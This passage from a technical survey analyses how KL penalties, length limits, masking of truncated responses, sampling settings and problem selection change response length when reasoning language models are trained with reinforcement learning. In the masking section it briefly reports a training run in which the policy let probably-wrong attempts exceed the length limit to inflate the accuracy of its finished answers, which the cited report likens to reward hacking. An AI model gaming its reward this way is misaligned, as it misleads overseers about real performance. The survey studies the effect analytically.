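| Any other token | 80% | 70% | 0.134 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
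| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

K1 is negative whenever the policy samples a token to which the reference model assigns a higher probability than the policy does, but its average is still the true divergence, 0.026. K3 adds $r-1$ to K1. This term averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so K3 has the same average as K1, and K3 is never negative. K2's average differs slightly from the true divergence.

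Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* that estimates for a whole response can be negative too. They reduce the noise by computing each next-token divergence from the models' full probabilities instead of from the sampled token alone.

### In the reward or in the loss

When PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, each token's update depends on the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this as punishing a token for the divergence of everything that follows it. Continuing a response therefore brings a larger penalty if the later tokens will differ from the reference, and this shortens responses in the exclamation-mark example.

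GRPO instead adds K3 to the loss, and the program differentiates each token's term separately. Tang and Munos point out that this ignores how a token affects the divergence at later tokens. In the exclamation-mark example, the K3 term pulls the stopping probability back toward the reference model's 1%, so responses still average about 100 tokens even though each token adds to the penalty.

The original GRPO loss also divides the KL terms by response length, so a response's total KL penalty doesn't grow just because it has more tokens. The penalty pulls each token of a 1,000-token response toward the reference model a tenth as strongly as it pulls each token of a 100-token response. The advantage's effect on each token shrinks by the same factor, so the relative strength of the two stays the same.

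In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with K1 or K3 in either place, using coefficients from 0.05 to 1. They measured accuracy and stability but not length. The table shows their results alongside each combination's effect on length in the exclamation-mark example, where no other reward acts on length.

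| Estimator and place | Length in the example | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | settles at about 50 tokens | stable |
| K1 in the loss | no average effect | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | keeps shrinking | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | settles at about 100 tokens | stable |

Only K1 in the reward gives the exact gradient of the penalty. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without holding the policy near the reference. Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects, including TRL, have code that differentiates KL estimates this way.

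With K3 in the reward, the policy in the example learns to stop ever sooner. The push toward stopping is proportional to the estimated cost of continuing for one more token. With K1, that cost is 0.01 for the wording plus $\log\big((1-p)/(1-p_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$ for the decision to continue. The second term becomes negative once the policy stops more readily than the reference, and at about 50 tokens it cancels the first, so the penalty no longer shortens responses. K3 is never negative, so nothing cancels the cost and the push toward stopping continues.

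This could explain some of the collapses that Shah and colleagues saw with K3 in the reward, which they attribute to the estimator's biased and noisy gradient. The response lengths in those runs would show whether the models had begun to stop too early.

Length could also affect comparisons of how well each method reduces the divergence. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, gradients for the whole response lowered the total divergence faster than token-level gradients did. They don't report length, and some of that gain could have come from shorter responses, because a sum over fewer tokens tends to be smaller.

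### When the penalty pays for extra tokens

K1's average equals the true divergence only if the program samples from the policy's own probabilities. The *Training FAQ* in Hugging Face's TRL documentation warns that some generation settings break this condition and can make the average estimate negative. Subtracting a negative penalty adds a bonus to the reward, and training may increase that bonus more easily than the reward itself.

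One such setting is top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens. Suppose $k$ is 2, and the reference model gives the top two tokens a probability of 45% each while the policy gives them 30% each. The true divergence is about 0.31 if the two models divide the remaining probability in the same proportions. But the program samples only the top two tokens, and K1 is −0.41 for both.

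If this happened at every step, each token would add to the reward. With a coefficient of 0.05, 100 extra tokens would add about 2.0, twice the reward for a correct answer. The policy would have a strong incentive to keep writing, even though the task reward didn't favor length.

K3 would give 0.09 for each of these tokens, so it wouldn't reward longer responses, but the estimate would still be wrong. PyTorch's TorchRL reference page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* notes that K3 stays nonnegative on tokens from another source but no longer estimates the KL divergence.

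A forced minimum length causes a similar error. The program ignores the end token until the response is long enough, whatever probability the policy gives it. The KL estimate can then be negative if the policy gives the end token a higher probability than the reference does. For example, if the policy gives it 90% and the reference gives it 1%, all the other tokens share 10% under the policy and 99% under the reference. If their relative probabilities are the same in both models, each forced token has a K1 of about −2.3. The FAQ attributes the negative estimate to a policy that gives the end token a very low probability, but that would make the other tokens more likely and K1 positive.

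This bonus doesn't necessarily lengthen responses beyond the minimum, because the policy earns it on tokens that the program forces it to write. A policy that keeps giving the end token 90% probability will usually stop soon after reaching the minimum.

Hugging Face recommends turning off top-k sampling and the minimum length, but doesn't report how much either one changes response length. The danger is greatest when the K1 estimate of KL is part of the reward, as it usually is in older RLHF code.

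### Training with and without the penalty

The most direct test of the penalty's effect on length is in *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to translate between English and Chinese. The model wrote its reasoning before the translation. The reward combined a format check with a score from COMETKiwi, a network trained on human judgments of translation quality. The paper compared a KL coefficient of 0.01 with no penalty and ran the experiment three times.

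Without the KL penalty, responses first got shorter, then fluctuated and drifted upward. The penalty limited this later growth. Translation quality improved about as much with the penalty as without it, and it made significant gains before step 400, about a quarter of the way through training, when length had not yet risen substantially. Feng and colleagues conclude that better translations don't depend on longer reasoning. They left the penalty out of their main runs because it kept the model from exploring different lengths.

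Removing the penalty allowed the growth but can't have caused it, because a term with a coefficient of zero contributes no gradient. The reward is not an obvious cause either. In another comparison, a model trained to translate without writing out reasoning scored 69.6 on COMETKiwi for English to Chinese, and one that reasoned first scored 69.4. If reasoning made so little difference, the reward did little to encourage longer reasoning. Some of the growth may have come from other parts of the update, which the experiment didn't vary.

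Singhal and colleagues found a similar effect in chat models. Tripling the KL penalty in PPO removed most of the length growth on WebGPT. If the penalty was part of the reward, as is usual with PPO, it also discouraged length more directly.

### A run with only the KL penalty

GRPO's advantages are zero on problems that the model never solves, so training on them seems to isolate the KL penalty. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four such problems from OlympiadBench. PPO had lengthened this model's responses on problems of this kind. With GRPO, the reward and the policy loss stayed at zero, and the responses quickly fell to fewer than 80 tokens.

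The size of the effect is uncertain. The text describes the model as converging to such short outputs, but the plot's caption refers to the minimum response length. With eight responses per problem, a few very short ones could lower the minimum while most stayed long.

Fatemi and colleagues suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller KL penalty. This can't explain how the collapse began, because the reference is the starting model and the divergence at the first step was zero for responses of every length. K3's gradient is also zero there. Once the policy has moved, K3 in the loss pulls each sampled token's probability back toward the reference model's. In the toy model, that restores the original length whether or not the program samples from the policy's own probabilities.

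Something else must have moved the policy first. Adam may have done so, because it can turn tiny rounding errors into normal-sized updates when the true gradient is zero. A bug in the KL computation could also have moved it. Repeating the run with the KL coefficient set to zero would show whether the KL term was involved.

Another experiment in the paper makes it less likely that the KL penalty shortens responses in general. Fatemi and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO on eight MATH problems. Once it solved them all consistently, the advantages were again zero and the KL term dominated. Responses to test problems got shorter in the first half of training, but in the second half their length fluctuated instead of continuing to fall.

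### How common the penalty still is

Many recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty, including *DAPO*, Open-Reasoner-Zero and the Dr. GRPO experiments. According to Shah and colleagues, *DAPO* omits it to let the policy explore further and to save memory, and Prime-RL, a library for large RL runs, seems to have removed its KL loss entirely. However, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a KL coefficient of 0.001 for reproducing DeepSeek-R1.

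Small KL coefficients have mostly shown little benefit for accuracy. *iGRPO* (2026), which has a model refine its own earlier attempts, reports only marginal gains from the penalty and drops it. In *AGPO* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 30.1% of AIME 2024 problems without the penalty and 28.5% with a coefficient of 0.001. However, performance without the penalty declined when training continued for hundreds of steps.

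Developers may still need the penalty when the model that writes the responses lags behind the one being updated, as often happens in large training runs. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the number puzzle Countdown with lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates. A coefficient of 0.005 stabilized training where it was otherwise unstable, whether they used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. The two could affect length differently, because only K1 in the reward penalizes the policy for the later divergence that a longer response brings.

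## How do sampling, length limits and the choice of problems change length?

The same reward rule and loss formula can shorten or lengthen responses, depending on the length limit and the training problems. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained with a limit of 8K (about 8,000) tokens until step 540 and 16K after that. Its responses stayed short under the first limit and began to grow as soon as the limit rose.

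### The length limit as a penalty

Because a verifier usually gives truncated responses 0, the Skywork report splits the expected reward under a limit of $L_{\max}$ tokens into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[P(|y|\le L_{\max})\cdot a(x)\big]$$

The first is the chance that a response finishes within the limit, and $a(x)$ is the accuracy of the responses that do. The policy can increase its reward by answering more accurately or by finishing more often. In the earlier example, the policy's long answers are correct 60% of the time and its short ones 40%. If the limit cuts off more than a third of the long answers, the short ones get more reward on average and the exact gradient shifts the policy toward them, so the shortening is reward-driven.

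At the start of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's 8K stage, about 40% of responses hit the limit. Training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps mainly because more responses finished within the limit. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. The stage cut average length on AIME 2024 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, measured with a 32K limit, and left accuracy about the same. The loss was averaged over all tokens in the batch, so dividing by each response's length can't explain the drop in length.

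*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview using GRPO with a 4K length limit and a reward for correctness alone. The model had already trained with limits of up to 24K. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also used truncation as the only length penalty, but changed how training normalizes advantages, clips updates and selects prompts. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

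| Starting model and training | Length before, after (tokens) | Accuracy before, after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, GRPO with a 4K limit | 5,118, 3,775 | 52.4, 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, DLER | 10,499, 2,466 | 51.7, 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, DLER | 7,747, 2,405 | 68.0, 69.7 |

The first row probably understates the starting length, because Wang and colleagues cut off test answers at 8K tokens. Even so, plain GRPO with a 4K limit produced shorter answers than LAPO (4,127 tokens) and ThinkPrune (4,004), two methods that are designed to shorten reasoning and were trained under the same limit. Papers that combine a length reward with a short limit may therefore credit the reward with shortening that the limit would have caused anyway.

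The limit also penalizes good reasoning. When Wang and colleagues cut the starting model's 8K responses to 4K, about 29% of the correct ones failed, most of them missing only the boxed answer or the last few steps. They suspect that this noise made accuracy unstable later in the run. Their method sets the advantage to zero for the most confident steps of failed responses and the least confident steps of correct ones. With it, answers shrank further, to 3,407 tokens, and accuracy rose to 54.5%, even though sparing parts of truncated responses could weaken the length penalty. One possible reason is that training no longer reinforced low-confidence digressions in correct answers.

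In DLER's experiments, length also depended on which prompts stayed in the batch. Early in training, all 16 responses scored 0 for nearly half the prompts. Later, all 16 scored 1 for about 40% of prompts. When training kept both kinds of prompts, length leveled off near 2,000 tokens, half the limit. When it discarded them and sampled others, length first fell, then climbed back toward the limit.

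Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to overfitting on easy prompts. That explanation is incomplete, because responses to a prompt that the model always solves have zero advantage in GRPO. But DLER also subtracts the batch average from the advantages. If it averages over tokens, long failures make the average negative, and responses to these easy prompts get a small positive advantage. Because the paper's formula also divides by response length, the optimizer would then favor short answers. Alternatively, discarding these prompts may only have sped up training by filling each batch with useful ones, in which case length might eventually have recovered even if they had been kept.

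### Leaving truncated answers out of the update

Some programs mask truncated responses by setting their advantage to zero, so that they don't contribute to the gradient. Masking affects length through the optimizer, and the effect depends on whether the masked responses still count toward the group's mean and standard deviation. The table gives the advantages for a group of eight responses, of which three are correct, one is wrong and four are truncated.

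| Treatment of truncated responses | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked, but counted in the group statistics | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Masked and left out of the group statistics | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* compares all three treatments with an 8K-token limit. The share of truncated responses fell quickly without masking, fell less with the second row's treatment, and rose steadily with the third row's.

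The advantages explain the order. In the second row, the advantages of the four finished answers add up to +3.1, so the update still favors finishing. In the third row they add up to zero, and running over the limit carries no penalty. The policy can then raise the accuracy of its finished answers by letting attempts that are probably wrong exceed the limit. In that run, accuracy among finished answers rose while overall training accuracy fell. The report compares this to reward hacking. With a 32K test limit, all three models were equally accurate, so the project stopped masking.

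*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA reasoning model, found that how much masking helps depends on the length limit. It clearly helped in the 8K stage, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit, and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking wrote more concise answers and scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 (71.4% versus 70.2%).

Responses in the 8K stage shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, although the project preferred masking truncated responses there. If those responses still counted toward the group mean, finished responses would have kept their advantage. Length rose in the next stage, but that stage had both a 16K limit and harder problems, so the increase can't be attributed to either one alone.

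*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of RL techniques, tested masking on Qwen3-8B models. With a 20K limit, responses were longer with masking than without it, as expected if masking removes a length penalty. The paper reports shorter responses with an 8K limit, but it's unclear whether they were shorter than without masking, which would contradict the Skywork result, or shorter than with the 20K limit.

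The researchers also found that, without masking, a growing share of the truncated responses repeated themselves endlessly, while with masking that share stayed low. They conclude that penalizing truncated responses damages the model's ability to stop at the right point. But the share could also grow because the penalty removes long, coherent answers first, leaving mostly repetitive ones among the few responses that still exceed the limit. Counting repetitive responses as a fraction of all responses would separate these explanations.

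### A graded penalty near the limit

With a hard limit, a correct answer that ends one token early earns full reward and one that needs a token more earns nothing. *DAPO* replaces this step with a slope by adding a penalty to the correctness reward:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0&|y|\le 16{,}384\\[1ex]\dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096}&16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[1ex]-1&|y|>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

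A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1 before the penalty. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5, and even one that ends just inside the limit earns more than a short wrong answer. The penalty gives the policy a signal to shorten its answers before the limit cuts off their conclusions. Because this length penalty is part of the reward, any shortening that follows from its exact gradient is reward-driven.

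A graded length penalty also affects problems that the model never solves. With a plain 0/1 reward, a quick wrong answer and a truncated one both score 0. With the penalty, the quick wrong answer scores higher, so the policy learns to stop sooner. The optimizer can greatly magnify this preference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If a group has 15 short wrong answers with no penalty and one long wrong answer with a penalty of 0.01, the long one gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if its penalty had been 1. *DAPO* avoids this case by discarding groups with no correct answer.

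On AIME 2024, masking truncated responses raised DAPO's accuracy from 30% to 36%, and the graded penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. According to the paper, both changes reduce noise in the reward. It gives no separate figures for their effects on length.

### Discarding easy and hard problems

Many training recipes discard problems that the model always or never solves, and which problems these are depends partly on the length limit. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the limit from 16K to 64K tokens cut the share of problems that counted as hard for the open model gpt-oss-120b from 33.1% to 10.6%. A short limit can therefore exclude problems that the model could solve with a long answer, and raising the limit later can bring them back.

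In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue that discarding easy problems lengthens responses. Easy problems have short solutions, so without them most of the reward comes from long answers, and the policy learns to write more on every problem. If a developer chooses the problems before training, this effect comes from the reward, because the choice changes the expected reward that the policy maximizes.

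The argument is weaker for discarding problems during training. Dropping a problem with 16 correct answers out of 16 removes no training signal for brevity, since its advantages are all zero. A problem that the model solves almost every time can provide such a signal. With 15 correct answers and one failure, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.26 and the failure has −3.87. If the failure is a long answer whose reasoning went astray or that hit the length limit, the update strongly discourages it. Permanently discarding such a problem because the starting model happened to solve it 16 times out of 16 would remove this signal.

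Bounhar and colleagues also give an argument from information theory, but it doesn't show that extra tokens increase the reward. On average, each additional token can only reduce the uncertainty about the model's final answer, so they see writing more as an easy way for the model to become more certain. But the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, and a model can become more certain of a wrong answer.

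They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with a 16K-token limit and no length reward. The first stage used a dataset with a high proportion of moderately easy problems. It excluded problems that the starting model solved in all 16 attempts but kept those the model never solved. The second stage used harder problems. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens, measured with a 42K-token limit.

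| Benchmark | Starting model | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 21,090 | 60.0%, 10,604 | 70.0%, 9,368 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6%, 5,466 | 95.0%, 3,575 | 95.2%, 3,162 |
| GSM-Plus | 89.1%, 1,792 | 89.2%, 2,124 | 89.0%, 1,893 |
| Average of six | 61.7%, 11,491 | 63.9%, 6,270 | 68.6%, 5,712 |

Average length fell by half, but the easy problems may not be the reason, since the paper has no comparison run without them. The 16K training limit may also have shortened responses. The starting model's answers on AIME 2025 were well over that limit, and more than 15% of training responses hit it at first. That share and average length both fell during training, as they did in runs that used a short limit without extra easy problems.

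The second stage also counts against their explanation. If problem difficulty set the length, training on harder problems should have made answers longer, but they became shorter still. On GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school problems, answers ended up slightly longer than at the start. A limit that mainly penalizes very long responses explains this better than the model learning to be brief in general. The accuracy loss on AIME 2025, at least, is small. The final difference of 3.3 points corresponds to one of the benchmark's 30 problems.

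### Changing the dataset

In the LUSPO paper, Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they changed the training problems but kept the same model and loss. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with the GSPO loss on ViRL39K, a set of science and mathematics questions that includes charts and diagrams, and its responses shrank. When they added the competition-style problems of DAPO-Math-17K, each with a blank image, responses grew. They attribute the reversal to the reward, since the added problems need more complex reasoning and longer answers are more likely to solve them.

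The reward can't be the whole explanation, because responses stayed long under LUSPO on ViRL39K alone. The shrinkage under GSPO therefore depended on its division by response length as well as on the data. In the toy example with two stop logits, that division lengthens responses when fewer than half the attempts succeed. Adding problems that the model usually fails could have reversed the optimizer's effect in the same way, even if longer answers were no more accurate.

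On the combined data, LUSPO's responses were longer than GSPO's throughout training. GSPO's average benchmark accuracy was 43.6% both with and without the added problems. Comparing the success rates of long and short answers to the same DAPO-Math-17K problem could separate the two effects.

Training on hard problems doesn't always reward long answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on single problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts. One geometry problem called for several steps of reasoning, but a response containing only the boxed answer earned full reward. When correct responses are this rare, one lucky guess can get a large advantage and teach the model to skip the reasoning.

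### Temperature and top-p

Even with the same problems and length limit, changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, changes response length before any training. The program divides the model's token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, while a value above 1 spreads probability more evenly. Suppose that after a finished answer, the end token has a 60% probability and four other tokens have 10% each. The model then stops 83% of the time at a temperature of 0.6, but only 53% of the time at 1.2.

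Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.7$, a token with a probability of 75% is always chosen. If that token is the end token, the model always stops there. If it is another token, the model can't stop at that point, even when the end token has the remaining 25%.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that sampling at a temperature other than 1 draws from a different distribution than the model's own. If the program computes gradients from the model's unmodified probabilities, the update no longer follows the exact gradient of that model's expected reward, and any resulting change in length comes from the optimizer. Using the same temperature in the gradient calculation removes this mismatch, but training then improves the model's behavior at that temperature.

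The mismatch alone doesn't consistently push GRPO toward longer or shorter responses. If reward is unrelated to length, the effects of a group's responses on length cancel on average, whatever distribution they came from. Sampling can affect length through the reward by producing more long successes or long failures. It can also turn the KL penalty into a bonus for extra tokens.

There is little evidence on how much temperature changes length. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, responses grew rapidly and accuracy on AIME 2024 was the highest of the three. The run at 0.6 had higher reward early on but fell behind later. They warn that a high temperature can produce repetition and gibberish, which could account for some of the extra length. Sampling from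 all three trained models at the same temperature would show how much of the difference in length the models had learned.

The Skywork and AceReason projects and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also compared temperatures, but they report accuracy, reward or entropy rather than length. None of these comparisons varied top-p. The LUSPO runs used a top-p of 0.7 throughout, so they can't show its effect.

Chen and colleagues also found that responses grew longer with 64 samples per prompt than with eight. Group size can affect length because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With eight samples, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gets about a quarter of the weight of one it solves half the time, assuming that correct and wrong answers differ equally in both. With 64 samples, the harder problem gets about two fifths of the weight. The exact gradient gives it about a fifth at any group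 size. Larger groups therefore give more weight to hard problems, which may call for longer answers, but the paper doesn't test whether this caused the growth.

### Different probabilities from the same model

Large training systems usually generate responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The samples therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated, and any effect of this mismatch on length comes from the optimizer rather than the reward.

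The usual correction reweights each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, but doesn't reweight for the text that came before it. Small differences add up over a long response. If log-probabilities differ by random errors of about 0.01 per token, the total over 10,000 tokens is typically off by about 1, which changes the probability of the whole response by a factor of almost three.

This mismatch can make training collapse. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL on a trillion-parameter model. In an uncorrected run, the gap between the engines widened sharply, entropy dropped to zero and the reward crashed. A corrected run stayed stable. The comparison covered the gap, entropy and reward, but not length.

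*Beyond Precision* (2026) links the mismatch to length more directly. It treats a surge in average response length as an early warning of instability and lowers the learning rate when one occurs. But longer responses accumulate more error, so growth that began for another reason could have widened the mismatch. A surge before a collapse therefore doesn't show that the mismatch lengthened the responses. Running the same training with both calculations in one engine would show whether the surge still occurs.

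## When reasoning models write more, does the extra length help?

With a reward for correct answers alone, the exact gradient lengthens responses only if writing more helps the model solve at least some problems. There is good evidence that it can, since reasoning models solve more hard problems when they are allowed to write more. But they also write thousands of tokens after settling on an answer, and their responses sometimes grow while accuracy stays the same.

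### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of length growth is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's average response on its training problems lengthened steadily over 10,400 update steps, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward covered only the final answer and the required format. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model reconsidered its work, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment." DeepSeek thinks the responses grew because the model learned by itself to reflect and try other approaches, which takes more tokens.

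There is a good case that the extra length helps. The reward didn't favor longer responses, and accuracy rose along with length for thousands of steps. The run also included something close to an experiment at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 and both length and performance jumped. If the extra tokens had been padding, we wouldn't expect accuracy to jump too.

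Responses grew similarly when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, from a starting length of about 500 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2% to 37%. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compares training with and without written reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning did little to determine or justify the answer, the final scores differed by only about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning scored about 18 points higher. This shows that some reasoning helps, but not that more reasoning helps further.

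A rise in both response length and accuracy doesn't show which one caused the other, and the Dr. GRPO experiments traced part of the length growth in smaller models to the loss. It is unclear how far that finding applies to R1-Zero. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability ratio of the whole response and doesn't divide by length, unlike the original GRPO loss. If DeepSeek's code followed the printed formula, division by length did not lengthen R1-Zero's responses.

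### Runs in which length and accuracy part ways

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. In the main run, responses grew from 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first 1,000 steps, and accuracy eventually rose from 19% to 89%.

Xie and colleagues compared two runs that used the same algorithm and starting model. In one, responses got slightly shorter while reward and validation accuracy improved considerably. In the other, responses kept growing but neither reward nor accuracy improved. They conclude that changes in length are probably a byproduct of training, not a cause of better reasoning.

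The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because the runs also differed in hyperparameters and puzzle difficulty. Reward didn't rise in the second run, so something other than the reward probably lengthened its responses. The extra length may still have been useful in the main run, where puzzles with more islanders have more cases to check.

Accuracy can also rise while responses shrink. When Chen and colleagues applied RL to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29% to 39% and its responses became slightly shorter. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median response length fell during training for Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B. Early in that training, some responses repeated themselves or ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

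The starting length may explain much of this difference. A base model that writes a few hundred tokens can improve by adding steps, while a model that already writes thousands can improve by cutting repetition and finishing within the token limit. A reward for correctness could therefore make responses longer or shorter.

### Why wrong answers are longer

Reasoning models' wrong answers are usually much longer than their correct ones. The table gives average lengths in tokens from *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*.

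| Model | MATH500 (correct, wrong) | AIME 2024 (correct, wrong) | MMLU-STEM (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518, 11,519 | 7,462, 14,269 | 1,577, 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204, 10,436 | 6,953, 14,576 | 818, 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477, 815 | 779, 989 | 382, 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529, 1,107 | 932, 1,333 | 383, 406 |

Chen and colleagues found gaps of similar size in the distilled models, including the 32-billion-parameter version, but the pattern doesn't hold for every model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's MATH-500 responses by length into ten equal groups. Accuracy fell in the longer groups for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models, but was nearly flat for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which got 84% of its longest responses right.

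These averages don't show that length causes errors, because hard problems lead to both long answers and wrong ones. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on each easy problem and gets 95% right, but uses 12,000 on each hard problem and gets 30% right. If half the problems are easy and half are hard, correct answers average 4,400 tokens and wrong ones about 11,300, a gap close to the first model's on MATH500. Length can't have caused any of the errors in this example, because all answers to a given problem are equally long.

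Fatemi and colleagues also suggest how length could do harm. A model may enter a state it is unlikely to recover from, such as endless repetition. If each further step carries a high risk of this, longer answers fail more often. The averages can't separate this effect from that of problem difficulty.

### Comparing answers to the same problem

Comparing answers to the same problem controls for difficulty. *Re²* (2026) uses 128 samples per problem and finds that even among answers to the same problem, longer ones are less often correct. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) found a weaker effect in Qwen3.5-9B, a recent reasoning model. In 387 pairs, each containing a correct and a wrong answer to the same hard problem, the shorter answer was correct 60% of the time. On another set of problems the figure was 54%, too close to 50% to be sure of a difference.

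The effect also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Length made little difference on questions that a model almost always or almost never solved. On questions it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers. Part of this peak may come from the method, because the study measured each answer's length relative to the correct answers to the same question. When a question has only a few correct answers, they lie closer to their own average than other answers do, which creates a peak there even if length doesn't matter.

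Longer answers to the same problem can be less accurate even when writing more helps. *Re²* attributes long answers mainly to early mistakes, such as choosing the wrong approach. Suppose 60% of attempts go smoothly, stop after 1,000 tokens and are correct 90% of the time. The other 40% run into trouble, continue to 5,000 tokens and are correct 40% of the time. Had they stopped at 1,000 tokens and guessed, only 10% would have been correct. Continuing therefore raises overall accuracy from 58% to 70%, and the exact gradient would favor continuing in the attempts that ran into trouble.

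Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to remove the effect of early mistakes. They sampled many answers per question from 25 models and paired a short answer with one that was at least 1.5 times as long and followed the same plan. Another language model judged whether the plans matched. On MATH-500, the longer answers were 0.5 points less accurate across 13 independently trained reasoning models and 1.9 points more accurate across five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Without the pairing, length and accuracy were negatively correlated in Qwen3-4B (−0.25).

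The content of the extra tokens mattered more than their number. Especially in the distilled models, the longer answer in a pair was more likely to beat the shorter one when it contained checks of the result, while restating and elaborating made no difference. But the comparison held the plan fixed, so it left out one of the main ways length could help. When a model abandons a failing approach and tries another, its answer gets longer and its plan changes.

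### Stopping a model partway through

For an idealized policy, the exact gradient depends on the difference in expected reward between stopping at a given point and continuing. Zhou, Rong and Lin estimated both rewards in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026). They had a model reason about MATH-500 problems and, every 512 tokens, made a copy that had to answer immediately while the original continued.

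Zhou and colleagues first looked at 379 points where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would already have answered correctly if stopped, so continuing could only lower accuracy. They sampled four new continuations from each point. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the correct answer. Models sometimes reason themselves out of a correct answer, but these losses came mostly from a few problems.

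Zhou and colleagues then looked at all unfinished responses. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of the forced answers fell by 8.3 points because responses to easy problems finished and dropped out of the group. Most of the finished responses were correct, so their departure lowered the average by 16.8 points. When the same responses were followed from one check to the next, accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points. For the 7-billion-parameter version, departures lowered the average by 24.4 points, and accuracy within the same responses rose by 20.0 points.

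The same pattern appeared in six models, although the gain was uncertain in a run that followed responses up to 16,384 tokens. A perfect stopping rule that knew the correct answers would have improved accuracy by only about 2 points. In these models, then, further reasoning usually raised the expected reward or left it unchanged.

The length of a response depends most on the places where the model might stop. The gradient for the end token includes the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of stopping. This factor is tiny in the middle of an argument, where the model almost never stops, and larger once the model has an answer and could either finish or check it again.

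Lorup made Qwen3.5-9B give an answer every 2,048 tokens and found the point after which the answer no longer changed. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the reasoning tokens came after this point, and on a broader set 64% did. In hindsight, this later reasoning was unnecessary.

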